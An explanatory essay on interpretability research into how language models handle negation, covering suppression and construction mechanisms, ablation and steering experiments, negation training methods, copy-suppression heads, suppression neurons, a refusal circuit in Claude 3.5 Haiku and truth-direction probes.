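A language model that completes "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" with "dog" could reach that answer in two ways. Under the suppression hypothesis, "animal" raises the logits of many animals, including frogs and dogs, and the model then lowers those of the amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, the model combines "not" and "amphibian" into a representation of the remaining possibilities, such as mammals and birds, which directly raises the logit of "dog". Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for both mechanisms inside open models. Earlier research had mostly favoured suppression because it had found parts of models that lower the logits of words already in the text.

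On either hypothesis, "not" has to interact with the phrase that follows it. Many factual prompts don't need such an interaction. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", for example, "Colosseum" and "country" can each raise the logit of "Italy" independently. Suppose "not" also acted independently, adding a fixed amount $c$ to the logit of "frog" minus the logit of "dog". Putting "not" before "an amphibian" should lower this difference, so $c$ must be negative, but putting it before "a mammal" should raise the difference, so $c$ must be positive. This is the XOR problem again, which no sum of separate contributions can solve.

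The model's final answer can't show which hypothesis is right, because under softmax, lowering every amphibian's logit by 3 has the same effect as raising every other word's by 3. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers have to check whether earlier layers represent "not an amphibian".

### Wrong answers that still move in the right direction

Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 pairs of factual prompts by hand, used GPT-4 to expand the set to 162, and put each pair into four sentence templates, making 648 pairs. The affirmative prompts have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not", as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a". Each prompt is scored on two candidate words, such as "dog" and "frog", and the model is right if the correct word gets the higher logit. The six models tested had about 7 billion parameters each and had not been fine-tuned as chatbots.

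| Model | Affirmative prompts right | Negated prompts right | Shift in the right direction | Negated prompts right with late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

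Llama-3.1 scores about 50% on the negated prompts, which is what guessing between two options would give, but far more than it would score if it ignored the "not". It would then choose the same word for both prompts in a pair, and since it is right on 95.2% of the affirmative prompts, it would be right on only 4.8% of the negated ones. Its actual score means that the negation correctly reversed its choice in at least 45.7% of the pairs.

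The fourth column counts smaller effects too. If "frog" leads "dog" by 5 on the affirmative prompt and by 1 on the negated one, the model still gets the negated prompt wrong, but the gap has shrunk by 4. The gap moved in the right direction in 95% to 98% of pairs. When the researchers repeated the calculation 500 times with randomly chosen answer words, the average shift was never as large.

This measure is lenient, however. It sets no minimum size for the shift, and some of the shift may come from "indeed", which could strengthen the link between "amphibian" and "frog". A model would also pass if "not" only weakened that link, without favouring any other animal. The results rule out the strong form of the prompt claim for these models, but they don't show that the models compute negation correctly.

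### Late attention and the old association

Each attention layer has several heads, which independently gather information from other tokens. Zhou and colleagues suspected that some late heads promote words that often occur with "amphibian", regardless of whether "not" comes before it. They switched heads off by letting each token draw only on itself and the first token, a marker without content. This ablation is fairly gentle because the last token of the prompt already gave 64% to 80% of its attention to those two positions.

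The last column of the table shows the best result from switching off all attention from some layer onward. Doing this from layer 17 of 32 raised Llama-3.1's result from 50.5% to 67.8%. By that layer, the model's accuracy on affirmative prompts had almost reached its normal level, so the later heads added little for those prompts.

Late attention therefore causes some of the errors, but probably not most of them. The researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts on which they report the results, which biases the results in the method's favor. Even so, Llama-3.1 did 27 percentage points worse on negated prompts than on affirmative ones. The researchers note that switching off a narrower band of layers might work better.

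The researchers also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training. Accuracy on negated prompts fell steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off. An untrained network would be right about half the time by chance, so the fall suggests that the model learned which words go together before it learned enough about what "not" changes. The recovery came from further training on next-token prediction. This is hard to reconcile with Quanta's statement that it is "impossible to learn" what "not" means from which words appear together, although the model's answers remained far from reliable. The researchers think the unhelpful heads may have formed during the early fall. Accuracy alone can't show this, and switching off the same heads in the early versions would be a better test.

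### The path from "not" to the answer

The researchers traced the rest of the process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Early attention layers copy information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal state at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not" or "indeed". The difference between the "not" and "indeed" states pointed in roughly the same direction whatever the phrase. At this stage the model seems to represent "amphibian" with a negation marker attached, much as Rumelhart and colleagues' network had a negation bit next to its ordinary bits.

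Attention in the middle layers then carries information from the negated phrase to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Switching off attention there in a narrow band around layer 14 of Llama sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts. Switching it off around layer 17 increased accuracy, and in much later layers it made little difference. Activation patching, in which the researchers replaced the attention output with the output from the affirmative prompt, also pointed to the middle layers.

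They applied the logit lens to the output of this attention to see what it carries. After "not" and "gas", the output promoted words including "solid". For "not in Asia", the promoted words included "America", and for places not near the ocean, they included "inland". The same outputs sometimes suppressed words for the negated concept, such as "Europeans" when the phrase was about Europe.

The feed-forward parts of later layers, roughly 17 to 25, turn this into an answer. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found a latent that promotes "Windows" and ".exe" when the prompt asks for operating systems that are not open source. Another latent promotes "metal" and "silver" when the prompt asks for things that are not gases at room temperature.

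In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) also found the most influential heads in the middle layers (4 to 6) of a much smaller model. Switching those heads off weakened the model's response to negation on the researchers' own sentences but slightly strengthened it on an outside benchmark, so the heads don't consistently help the model respond to negation.

### How much the signs of construction prove

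Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms and rely more on construction. For each negated prompt, they took the ten words that the attention output promoted most in each of layers 10 to 18, and used another language model, gpt-oss-120b, to mark those related to "not Y". It marked at least one word in more than 80% of the prompts. They repeated the test with the most suppressed words, and it marked words related to Y in more than 30% of the prompts.

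A prompt has nine chances to pass this test, one for each layer. If the labelling model wrongly found a match in 16% of layers, and these errors were independent, 80% of prompts would pass by chance. The researchers don't report how often the model found such words for affirmative prompts, which would have given a baseline. They told it to look for evidence of "not Y" and leave out doubtful cases, but their own example accepts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable".

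The comparison between 80% and 30% is also uneven. Only a few words are closely related to "Asia", whereas the name of any place outside Asia could count as related to "not in Asia". This makes the test for construction easier to pass. The better evidence is that the matches peak at layer 14, where switching off attention does the most damage. We would not expect random matches to cluster there.

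The logit lens adds uncertainty because the state in a middle layer may not be in the format that the last layer uses. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes the method's failure in middle layers as well documented. One remedy is a "tuned lens", which learns a separate correction for each layer. Even a correct reading is correlational. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the decoded words show at most what could be recovered from an activation, not what the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that the top words may omit information that later layers depend on, so suppression could be more common than 30%.

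The sparse-autoencoder examples are more illustration than measurement. The researchers examined about 20 prompts, with around 50 latents each, and found 13 interpretable latents that promoted suitable words, from 8 of the prompts. The words these latents suppressed mostly made no sense. This is consistent with construction playing a larger role, but it may also mean that the words a latent suppresses are harder to interpret.

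### "What is not the capital of Spain?"

*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, by Jongwook Yoon and colleagues, tested more recent models with a much larger set of questions. The researchers took questions from six benchmarks covering facts, reasoning about documents, and pictures, and negated each one with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". After filtering, they had 105,048 examples. Among the questions a model had answered correctly without the negation, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version.

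| Model | Same answer repeated | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |

OLMo and Llama can't process pictures, so their figures cover only four of the benchmarks. When a model changed its answer, it almost always gave another answer of the right kind, such as a different city instead of "Madrid". Larger Gemma models repeated their answers less often. On average, models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it, although the strength of this pattern varied by model.

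A chatbot trained to be helpful might process the "not" in "What is not the capital of Spain?" correctly and still answer "Madrid". People rarely ask such questions, so it might treat the word as a mistake, as a person might. The researchers' filter doesn't rule this out. They had GPT-5.6 Luna check that each question was grammatical and clear, but told it not to reject questions for being unusual, and the set includes "What is never the capital of India?"

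Naturalness mattered for BERT, but it probably doesn't fully explain the results here, because Zhou and colleagues used more ordinary sentences and models with no chatbot training, and those models also made many errors. Telling a model that the "not" is deliberate would help show whether it misunderstands the word or assumes the user included it by mistake. Yoon and colleagues built an instruction-based version of the questions but left it out of the final benchmark. Until someone compares results with and without such an instruction, the repetition rates are best treated as upper limits on how often chatbots misprocess "not" in these questions.

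GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, including its own. On a sample of answers from Gemma 3 12B, its decisions about repetition matched the researchers' majority view 98% of the time. Deciding whether two answers are the same leaves little room for favouritism, so the model judging its own answers is a smaller problem than the oddness of the questions.

### A shared direction for "not"

To see how negation reaches the answer, Yoon and colleagues compared the internal state at the last token of each prompt with and without the negation. Most of their detailed results are for Gemma 3 12B, on questions where it had changed its answer successfully. If $h_i$ is the state for question $i$ and $h_i^{\text{neg}}$ the state for its negated version, the average change is

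$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i\right)$$

The individual changes were closely aligned with $d$ in the middle layers, even though the answers differed. Their average cosine similarity with $d$ reached 0.85, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The researchers then subtracted multiples of $d$ from the state for the negated question. At the most effective setting, this restored the original answer in 48.6% of cases, so the model would again reply "Madrid" even though the prompt still contained "not".

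The effect was weaker in some other models. At a fixed layer, subtracting $d$ once raised the share of original answers from 4.6% to 41.8% in Gemma 3 12B and from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. In Llama 3.1 8B it made no difference (19.6% against 19.7%). Layer 24, where the researchers tested Llama, was a poor choice because the effect was largest at layer 13, close to the layer that Zhou and colleagues had identified in the version without chatbot training.

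A similar direction can insert or remove negation during translation in all these model families. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, calculated one from 150 pairs of sentences such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They added or subtracted a multiple of it while six models translated new sentences. With English sentences, this inserted a negation 87% to 99% of the time and removed one 77% to 95% of the time, leaving the rest of the content intact. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 95% and 91%. A typical random direction never worked. A direction calculated from English also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese sentences.

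The effect may be so much stronger in translation because the model only has to carry the negation over, not find another answer. Nguyen and colleagues also changed the state at every token of the sentence and used larger multiples of the direction. The direction represents more than a particular word. Subtracting it reversed the meaning in 68% of the 44 cases where models had translated a Chinese negation with an antonym or a negative prefix, such as "unwilling".

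In each of three models, the researchers also found a single sparse-autoencoder latent that responds selectively to negated sentences and can insert or remove a negation. The latent detects the presence of a negation, so it is not an encoded absence as Hesse and colleagues defined it. A model can still represent "not X" by combining this latent with its representation of X, without needing a separate "not X" feature for every concept.

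*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models given worked examples of a task form an internal vector that represents it. Such vectors formed for the task of picking out the negating word, but less readily for the task of identifying the part of the sentence that it negates.

### Weaker retrieval and a favoured alternative

In Gemma 3 12B, "not" affects the last token mostly through the words that state the relation, such as "the capital of". It changes the state at those words in layers 8 to 11, and they then affect the last token in layers 22 to 25. The direct route from "not" to the last token has almost no effect. *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a separate study of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, also found that negation first merges with information about the relation, then reduces attention to the subject.

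Yoon and colleagues describe three changes that follow. Some heads attend less to "Spain", the word that leads to "Madrid". Others attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer within the right category. Some neurons in the feed-forward layers then promote particular members of that category, such as "Paris".

Less attention to "Spain" weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". In successful cases, the share of one head's attention on words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. A model can therefore avoid an answer by not looking it up, although Mann and colleagues argued that a model has to activate a concept to suppress it. Reduced retrieval would be only part of the process, because restoring that head's contribution from "Spain" alone barely changed the answer.

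A set of 256 neurons had a larger effect. When the researchers reset these neurons to the activations they had for the question without "not", the original answer became nearly 60 times as probable on average and the alternative about 12 times less probable. Part of the second change follows automatically from the first, because softmax probabilities sum to 1. When the researchers doubled the changes that negation had caused in these neurons, the original answer became much less probable, but the alternative also became slightly less probable, so in absolute terms these neurons suppressed more than they promoted.

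The neurons tended to promote the same alternatives within a category, whatever the original answer was. This works until the favourite is the answer to avoid. Suppose that "not" lowers the original answer's logit by 2 and always raises that of "Paris" by 2:

| Question | Logit of "Madrid" | Logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Spain? | 5 | 2 |
| What is not the capital of Spain? | 3 | 4 |
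| What is the capital of France? | 2 | 5 |
| What is not the capital of France? | 2 | 5 |

For Spain, the answer changes from "Madrid" to "Paris". For France, the two effects cancel out and the model repeats "Paris". The benchmark results fit this pattern. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answers less often when the correct answer to the original question was also the answer they gave most often to negated questions.

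When the model repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. The head that had reduced its attention to 8.6% in successful cases reduced it only to 17.2% in these. The researchers artificially strengthened the changes on questions where Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer. Removing the contributions of five retrieval heads left 94.9% of the answers unchanged, whereas doubling the changes in the 256 neurons left 58.6% unchanged. As in Rana's tests with forbidden words, the feed-forward parts mattered more than attention.

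### Whether the alternative is built from what was negated

Both studies find suppression and promotion, and both find that "not" first affects the negated phrase or the relation, and then the answer. They disagree about what the model promotes. Zhou and colleagues argue that the promoted concept depends on the negated one, as "solid" depends on "gas". Yoon and colleagues argue that the model promotes a default answer from the category and doesn't reliably use the original answer to determine what to exclude.

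The examples of Zhou and colleagues don't show whether the model promotes "solid" because the prompt negates "gas", or by default whenever "not" appears with a state of matter. A test could keep the category the same and change what is excluded. If "not a gas" and "not a solid" both promote "solid", then "solid" is a default. If "not a solid" promotes "liquid" or "gas" instead, the promotion depends on what the prompt negates.

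Yoon and colleagues came closer to this test. They used training to find a small set of directions, called a subspace, that affects which member of a category the model prefers. Copying the part of the state in this subspace from a question about France to one about Spain should shift the answer from "Madrid" toward "Paris". Negating questions within a category tended to change this part of the state in the same direction, even when the original answers differed. These changes favoured the model's most common negated answer. But in Gemma 3 12B, copying this part of the state moved the preference only 32% to 38% of the way to the other answer, so information about what to exclude could lie elsewhere in the state.

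The two kinds of prompt also differ in how much training encourages a model to construct an alternative. The question about Spain rules out one city among thousands, so a model that always names the same city is almost always correct, and cross-entropy would do little to discourage this. "Not an amphibian" rules out a whole class of animals. A fixed answer of "dog" works for that prompt and for "not a reptile", but it fails for "not a mammal", so training rewards a model for taking the excluded class into account. The same model might construct an alternative for prompts like these and give a fixed answer for capitals.

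The two explanations of failure are easier to reconcile. In one, late attention overrides a correct computation, and in the other, the correction is too weak. In both, the model fails because support for the original answer outweighs the effect of "not". The experiments change this balance either by weakening the support or by strengthening the effect. Yoon and colleagues suspected that failures start with stronger retrieval of the original answer, but their direct test found no sign of this in any of four models.

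Yoon and colleagues also contrast models with people, who, according to classical accounts, first represent the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. Later research suggests that people don't always follow this order. Neither study tested people on the same prompts.

### Training a stronger correction

If negation moves the logits the right way but not far enough, training can ask for a larger movement in the same direction. Yoon and colleagues call their version Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. For each question, they take the model's logits without the negation, $z$, and with it, $z^{\text{neg}}$, and calculate a target

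$$\tilde{z} = z + \beta\,(z^{\text{neg}} - z), \qquad \beta \ge 1$$

They choose the smallest $\beta$, up to a limit of 20, for which some other answer beats the original by as much as the original had led its closest rival. Suppose "Madrid" has a logit of 8 and "Paris" 4 without the "not", and 6 and 5 with it. "Madrid" led by 4, so "Paris" must now lead by 4. Negation lowered "Madrid" by 2 and raised "Paris" by 1. Multiplying both changes by a $\beta$ of 2.67 gives "Madrid" 2.67 and "Paris" 6.67. If the model had been more confident of "Madrid", the target would give the alternative a larger lead.

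Training then brings the model's probabilities for the negated question close to the softmax of $\tilde{z}$, while a second term in the loss discourages changes in how it answers the question without the "not". Nobody has to supply an alternative answer, because the target comes from the model's own response to the negation.

They trained Gemma 3 12B in this way on questions from one benchmark and compared this with three other methods. For unlikelihood loss, which Hosseini and colleagues had used on BERT, they penalised the original answer. For ordinary cross-entropy, the target was an answer to another question of the same type. For DPO, they used such an answer as the preferred response and the original answer as the rejected one. The table gives the results on the other five benchmarks. "Variety" is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within each group of similar questions,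 and the last column is the average score on four tests of general ability.

| Training | Changed answers | Of the right kind | Variety | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO stopped most of the repetition, but many of the new answers were not the kind of thing the question asked for, such as a city or a person. BERT had the same fault after unlikelihood training. Cross-entropy kept the answers in the right category but made them monotonous. On the benchmark used for training, one answer accounted for 92% of replies within a typical group. The researchers drew the targets at random from many possible answers, so training did not strongly favor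 any of them. Always choosing the model's most probable answer would then turn a slight preference into nearly identical replies.

ALiT avoided both problems, probably because the movement it amplifies already keeps the answer in its category. But it also amplifies the push toward the favourite. In a separate breakdown, ALiT raised the share of changed answers only from 34.2% to 40.2% when the original answer was also the favourite, but from 53.2% to 67.1% when the two differed. Both of ALiT's shares are below the 85.0% in the table, so either the breakdown covers a different sample of questions or one set of results is wrong.

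## Evidence from inside language models on suppression without the word "not"

Language models also lower the probability of likely words when the prompt contains no negation. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found attention heads and neurons whose main effect is to lower particular logits. These models were small and had been trained only to predict the next token, so nobody had explicitly trained them to develop such components.

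### Heads that oppose the right answer

An early example came from GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how the model predicts the next word of a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave the name that appears once (here "Mary") a higher probability than the repeated name ("John") in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of this type.

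Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to turn the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John". The name movers copy whichever name they attend to into the prediction, so they copy "Mary".

To measure each head's direct effect on the answer, the researchers replaced its direct contribution to the output with the one it makes for a sentence containing three unrelated names. Doing this to a name mover narrowed the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John", but doing it to two other heads widened the gap. These "negative name movers" also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit. When the researchers gave them single names and reversed the sign of their output, the name had one of the five highest logits 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

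It seems odd that training on right answers should produce heads that suppress the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge", which limits the loss when it is confidently wrong. Their task couldn't test this because the model nearly always copied the right name.

### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of the two heads on ordinary web text and found a more general mechanism. It has three steps:

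1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love" again.
2. The head uses this prediction to find the earlier "love" and attends to it.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", so other words, including "war", become more probable.

In the sentences about Mary and John, the word that earlier layers copied was the right answer, so the same mechanism did harm.

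Suppose the earlier layers give "love" a logit of 3, "war" 2 and a third word 0, and the head then lowers the logit of "love" by 2.

| | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "love" | 0.705 | 0.245 |
| Probability of "war" | 0.259 | 0.665 |
| Loss if the text has "war" | 1.35 | 0.41 |
| Loss if the text has "love" | 0.35 | 1.41 |

The head reduces the average loss if "love" comes next less than about 47% of the time in contexts like this one. If the earlier layers give "love" a probability of 70.5% but the word comes next only 20% of the time, the average derivative of the loss with respect to its logit is 0.505, so training favours weight changes that lower the logit in those contexts.

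The researchers checked the mechanism in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token made it one of the ten whose scores the head lowered most. For 95.7%, when the model was predicting the token, the head's attention score was higher for that token than for any other. These tests used idealised inputs, so the researchers also restricted the head to copy suppression, so that it could only lower the scores of words that were already in the text and that the model was predicting. The restricted head kept 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions for web text.

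McDougall and colleagues don't know why copy suppression heads form. The heads may correct early layers that copy too readily, or reduce overconfidence in general. The head the researchers studied made predictions less concentrated and less overconfident, while most other heads did the opposite. But a model that copies too readily is also overconfident, so this result fits both explanations. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors to read and predict words, which tends to make it predict the current word again, and the heads may cancel this side effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, a family of open models that uses separate vectors.

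Copy suppression also makes ablation results harder to interpret. If researchers switch off the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads stop lowering that prediction. The answer then changes less than the importance of the name movers would suggest. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of this compensation in later heads. A small effect from an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a part is unimportant, including in ablations of negation heads.

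### Suppression neurons

The feed-forward layers also contain suppressors. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) calculated how much each neuron's output weights raise or lower the logit of every token. Some "prediction neurons" raise the logits of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. "Suppression neurons" lower the logits of a related set, such as tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

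Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, and then suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them in the last layers. The researchers found this pattern in five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights, so it is not an accident of one training run. Five Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, showed largely the same pattern.

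A few neurons seem to lower the model's confidence without singling out any word. One neuron in GPT-2 medium has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the number by which the last layer divides the model's internal state, which brings all the logits closer together. For example, halving the logits 2, 1 and 0 lowers the highest probability from 0.665 to 0.506. Gurnee and colleagues showed this by fixing the neuron's activation at artificial values, so they couldn't be sure that the model normally uses it this way.

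Later results broadly agree. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that neurons with close counterparts in separately trained models appear early in training and mostly persist. Switching them off changed predictions much more than switching off other neurons. The study covers these neurons in general, but Gurnee and colleagues had earlier found that nearly all of those in later layers make some tokens more likely, some less likely, or both.

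In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported similar features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model. When the model was about to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a late feature lowered the logit of "Austin", the right answer. A feature of the same type lowered the logit of "rabbit" but raised those of the fragments "ra" and "bit", which suggests that it may affect how the model spells a word as well as how confident it is. The researchers suspect that these features regulate confidence but are unsure exactly what they do.

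### Whether lowering a logit amounts to "not"

A defender of the representation claim can reply that lowering the logit of "love" is different from having a concept of "not love". Gurnee and colleagues describe suppression neurons as carrying out an action, like motor neurons that move a muscle, rather than representing a property of the input.

Their measurements support the reply. Neurons that lower the logits of year tokens are active far more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. If they meant "the next token is not a year", they should be active mostly when something else comes next. The researchers think these neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain. In the middle of a recipe, for example, the logit of "1970" is already low, so it doesn't need to be lowered.

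Copy suppression also starts with something present, a predicted word that occurs earlier in the text. The head doesn't need to represent that "love" is the wrong answer, and in the sentences about Mary it suppresses the right answer. These suppressors are therefore poor evidence against the representation claim, but they are good evidence against the loss claim, since training on right answers built parts that push outputs down.

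The sentences about Mary and John contain a better candidate. The model has to choose a name that occurs in the sentence and is *not* the repeated one, which is a case of "c and not x". The heads that steer attention away from "John" implement the "not x" part. If a name mover attends less to a name when the sentence repeats it, its attention encodes the absence of a repetition, much as a neuron can. But the heads that cause this still respond to a repetition that is present. A clearer test would be a feature that is active because something is missing and that determines what the model does.

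### A refusal that recognised names switch off

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found features of this kind. The researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model apologised and replied that it had no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate this group, so it is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names activate it further, and these are also on by default when a name appears. If the model recognises the name, features for known people and known answers inhibit both groups. In simplified form:

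$$r = \text{ReLU}(a + u - k)$$

Here $r$ is the activation of the "can't answer" features, $a$ the input from the conversation, $u$ the input from the unfamiliar-name features, and $k$ the inhibition from the known-answer features. With invented numbers, a question about Batkin might give $a = 1$, $u = 1$ and $k = 0$, so $r = 2$ and the model declines to answer. A question about Jordan might give $a = 1$, $u = 0$ and $k = 3$, so $r = 0$ and the model answers.

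The refusal works like the simple ReLU units that detect an absence, because the conversation activates it and a recognised name inhibits it. The model can refuse without a feature for Batkin, since the refusal stays active by default.

The researchers tested the connections by artificially changing the features. When they boosted the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. This result is cleaner evidence than comparing Batkin with Jordan, because the prompt stayed the same. When they inhibited the known-answer features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

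Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the question about Jordan wasn't enough to produce a refusal. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the features are probably only part of the mechanism. *Circuit Tracing* explains that the researchers' maps of connections come from a replacement model, in which a more interpretable component stands in for the feed-forward parts, so a connection on a map may not exist in the same form in the original model.

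*Do I Know This Entity?* independently supports the main idea. It used sparse autoencoders to find directions that detect whether a model recognises a person or a film, and reports that these directions affect the model's behaviour. A forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, provides weaker evidence. Boosting features for Jordan in a small Google model raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, but features specific to Jordan can promote "basketball" directly, without switching off a refusal.

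The switch in Claude can misfire because recognising a name is different from knowing the answer. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named one that he didn't write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers inhibited them strongly enough, the model refused to answer. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model replied that it didn't know of a specific paper. With invented numbers again, Karpathy's name might give $a = 1$, $u = 0$ and $k = 1.2$, which is enough to cancel the refusal even though the model has no correct title to give.

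Next-token prediction alone probably didn't create this default. When the researchers gave Claude the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Anthropic had trained it not to make such guesses when acting as an assistant, so the apology was a target. The model also learned a feature that stays active until a known name inhibits it. That feature was not a target, so a defender of the representation claim can't say that the model learned only the target. The feature is active partly because the model has not recognised a name, and according to the representation claim no such feature can exist, whatever output it helps produce.

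### Truth, falsity and polarity

If a model can represent that something is false, it might use a single "false" feature for every statement. Researchers have looked for one with probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state as it processes a statement to estimate whether the statement is true.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on statements such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and tested them on statements about other subjects. They used LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, and read its state at three late layers. The table shows the range of accuracy across those layers.

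| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated, after training on affirmative statements only | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after adding negated statements about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

The negated statements were simple, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half were true, so a score of 37% is worse than guessing. Adding some negated statements to the training data helped only a little, even though the training data then also included the affirmative version of every test statement. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found a property that correlates with truth in affirmative statements, not truth itself.

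In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation. They approximated the internal state $h$ for a statement as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average state for statements of that kind on that topic. $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$, the polarity, is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $t_G$ is a general truth direction, and $t_P$ is a direction whose meaning depends on polarity.

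The product $\tau p$ is 1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 otherwise. The last column shows a probe that gives $t_P$ twice the weight of $t_G$.

| Statement | Position on $t_G$ ($\tau$) | Position on $t_P$ ($\tau p$) | Probe's score ($\tau + 2\tau p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India (true) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Bhopal is in France (false) | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Bhopal is not in India (false) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
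| Bhopal is not in France (true) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The two directions always agree for affirmative statements, so training a probe only on those doesn't favor $t_G$, and the probe learns a mixture of the two. This probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones wrongly. With equal weights, both negated statements would score 0. A mixture that leans toward $t_P$ could therefore explain accuracies below 50%.

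Bürger and colleagues separated the two directions in Llama 3 8B by training on both affirmative and negated statements. They measured how well each direction distinguishes true from false statements by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The general direction, $t_G$, had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. For $t_P$, it was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, none of which were in the training data.

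A feature that is active for false affirmative statements is therefore not necessarily a "false" feature. If it follows the negative end of $t_P$, it will also be active for the true statement "Bhopal is not in France". Researchers can rule this out only by testing negated statements. Computing $\tau$ from the presence of "not" and the truth of the sentence without it is an XOR problem, so a model with a direction like $t_G$ must have combined the negation with the rest of the sentence rather than only representing each separately. For "Bhopal is not in France", the model's state seems to reflect both that the statement is true and that the version without "not" is false.

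Bürger and colleagues found the same two directions in several other models, including a version of Llama 3 8B without chatbot training. They noted that other kinds of statement might need further directions. They didn't change the state along these directions to see whether the model's answers changed, so their evidence is correlational.

Whether the truth direction still works on negated statements seems to depend on the model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 70B. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures came more from the models than from the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so a probe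 could meet their standard and still get many negated statements wrong.

They also checked whether the probes could have created the truth direction themselves. On affirmative statements about animals, probes of Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 1.0. When the researchers replaced the model's weights with random ones, the probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, so the model had learned the distinction in training.

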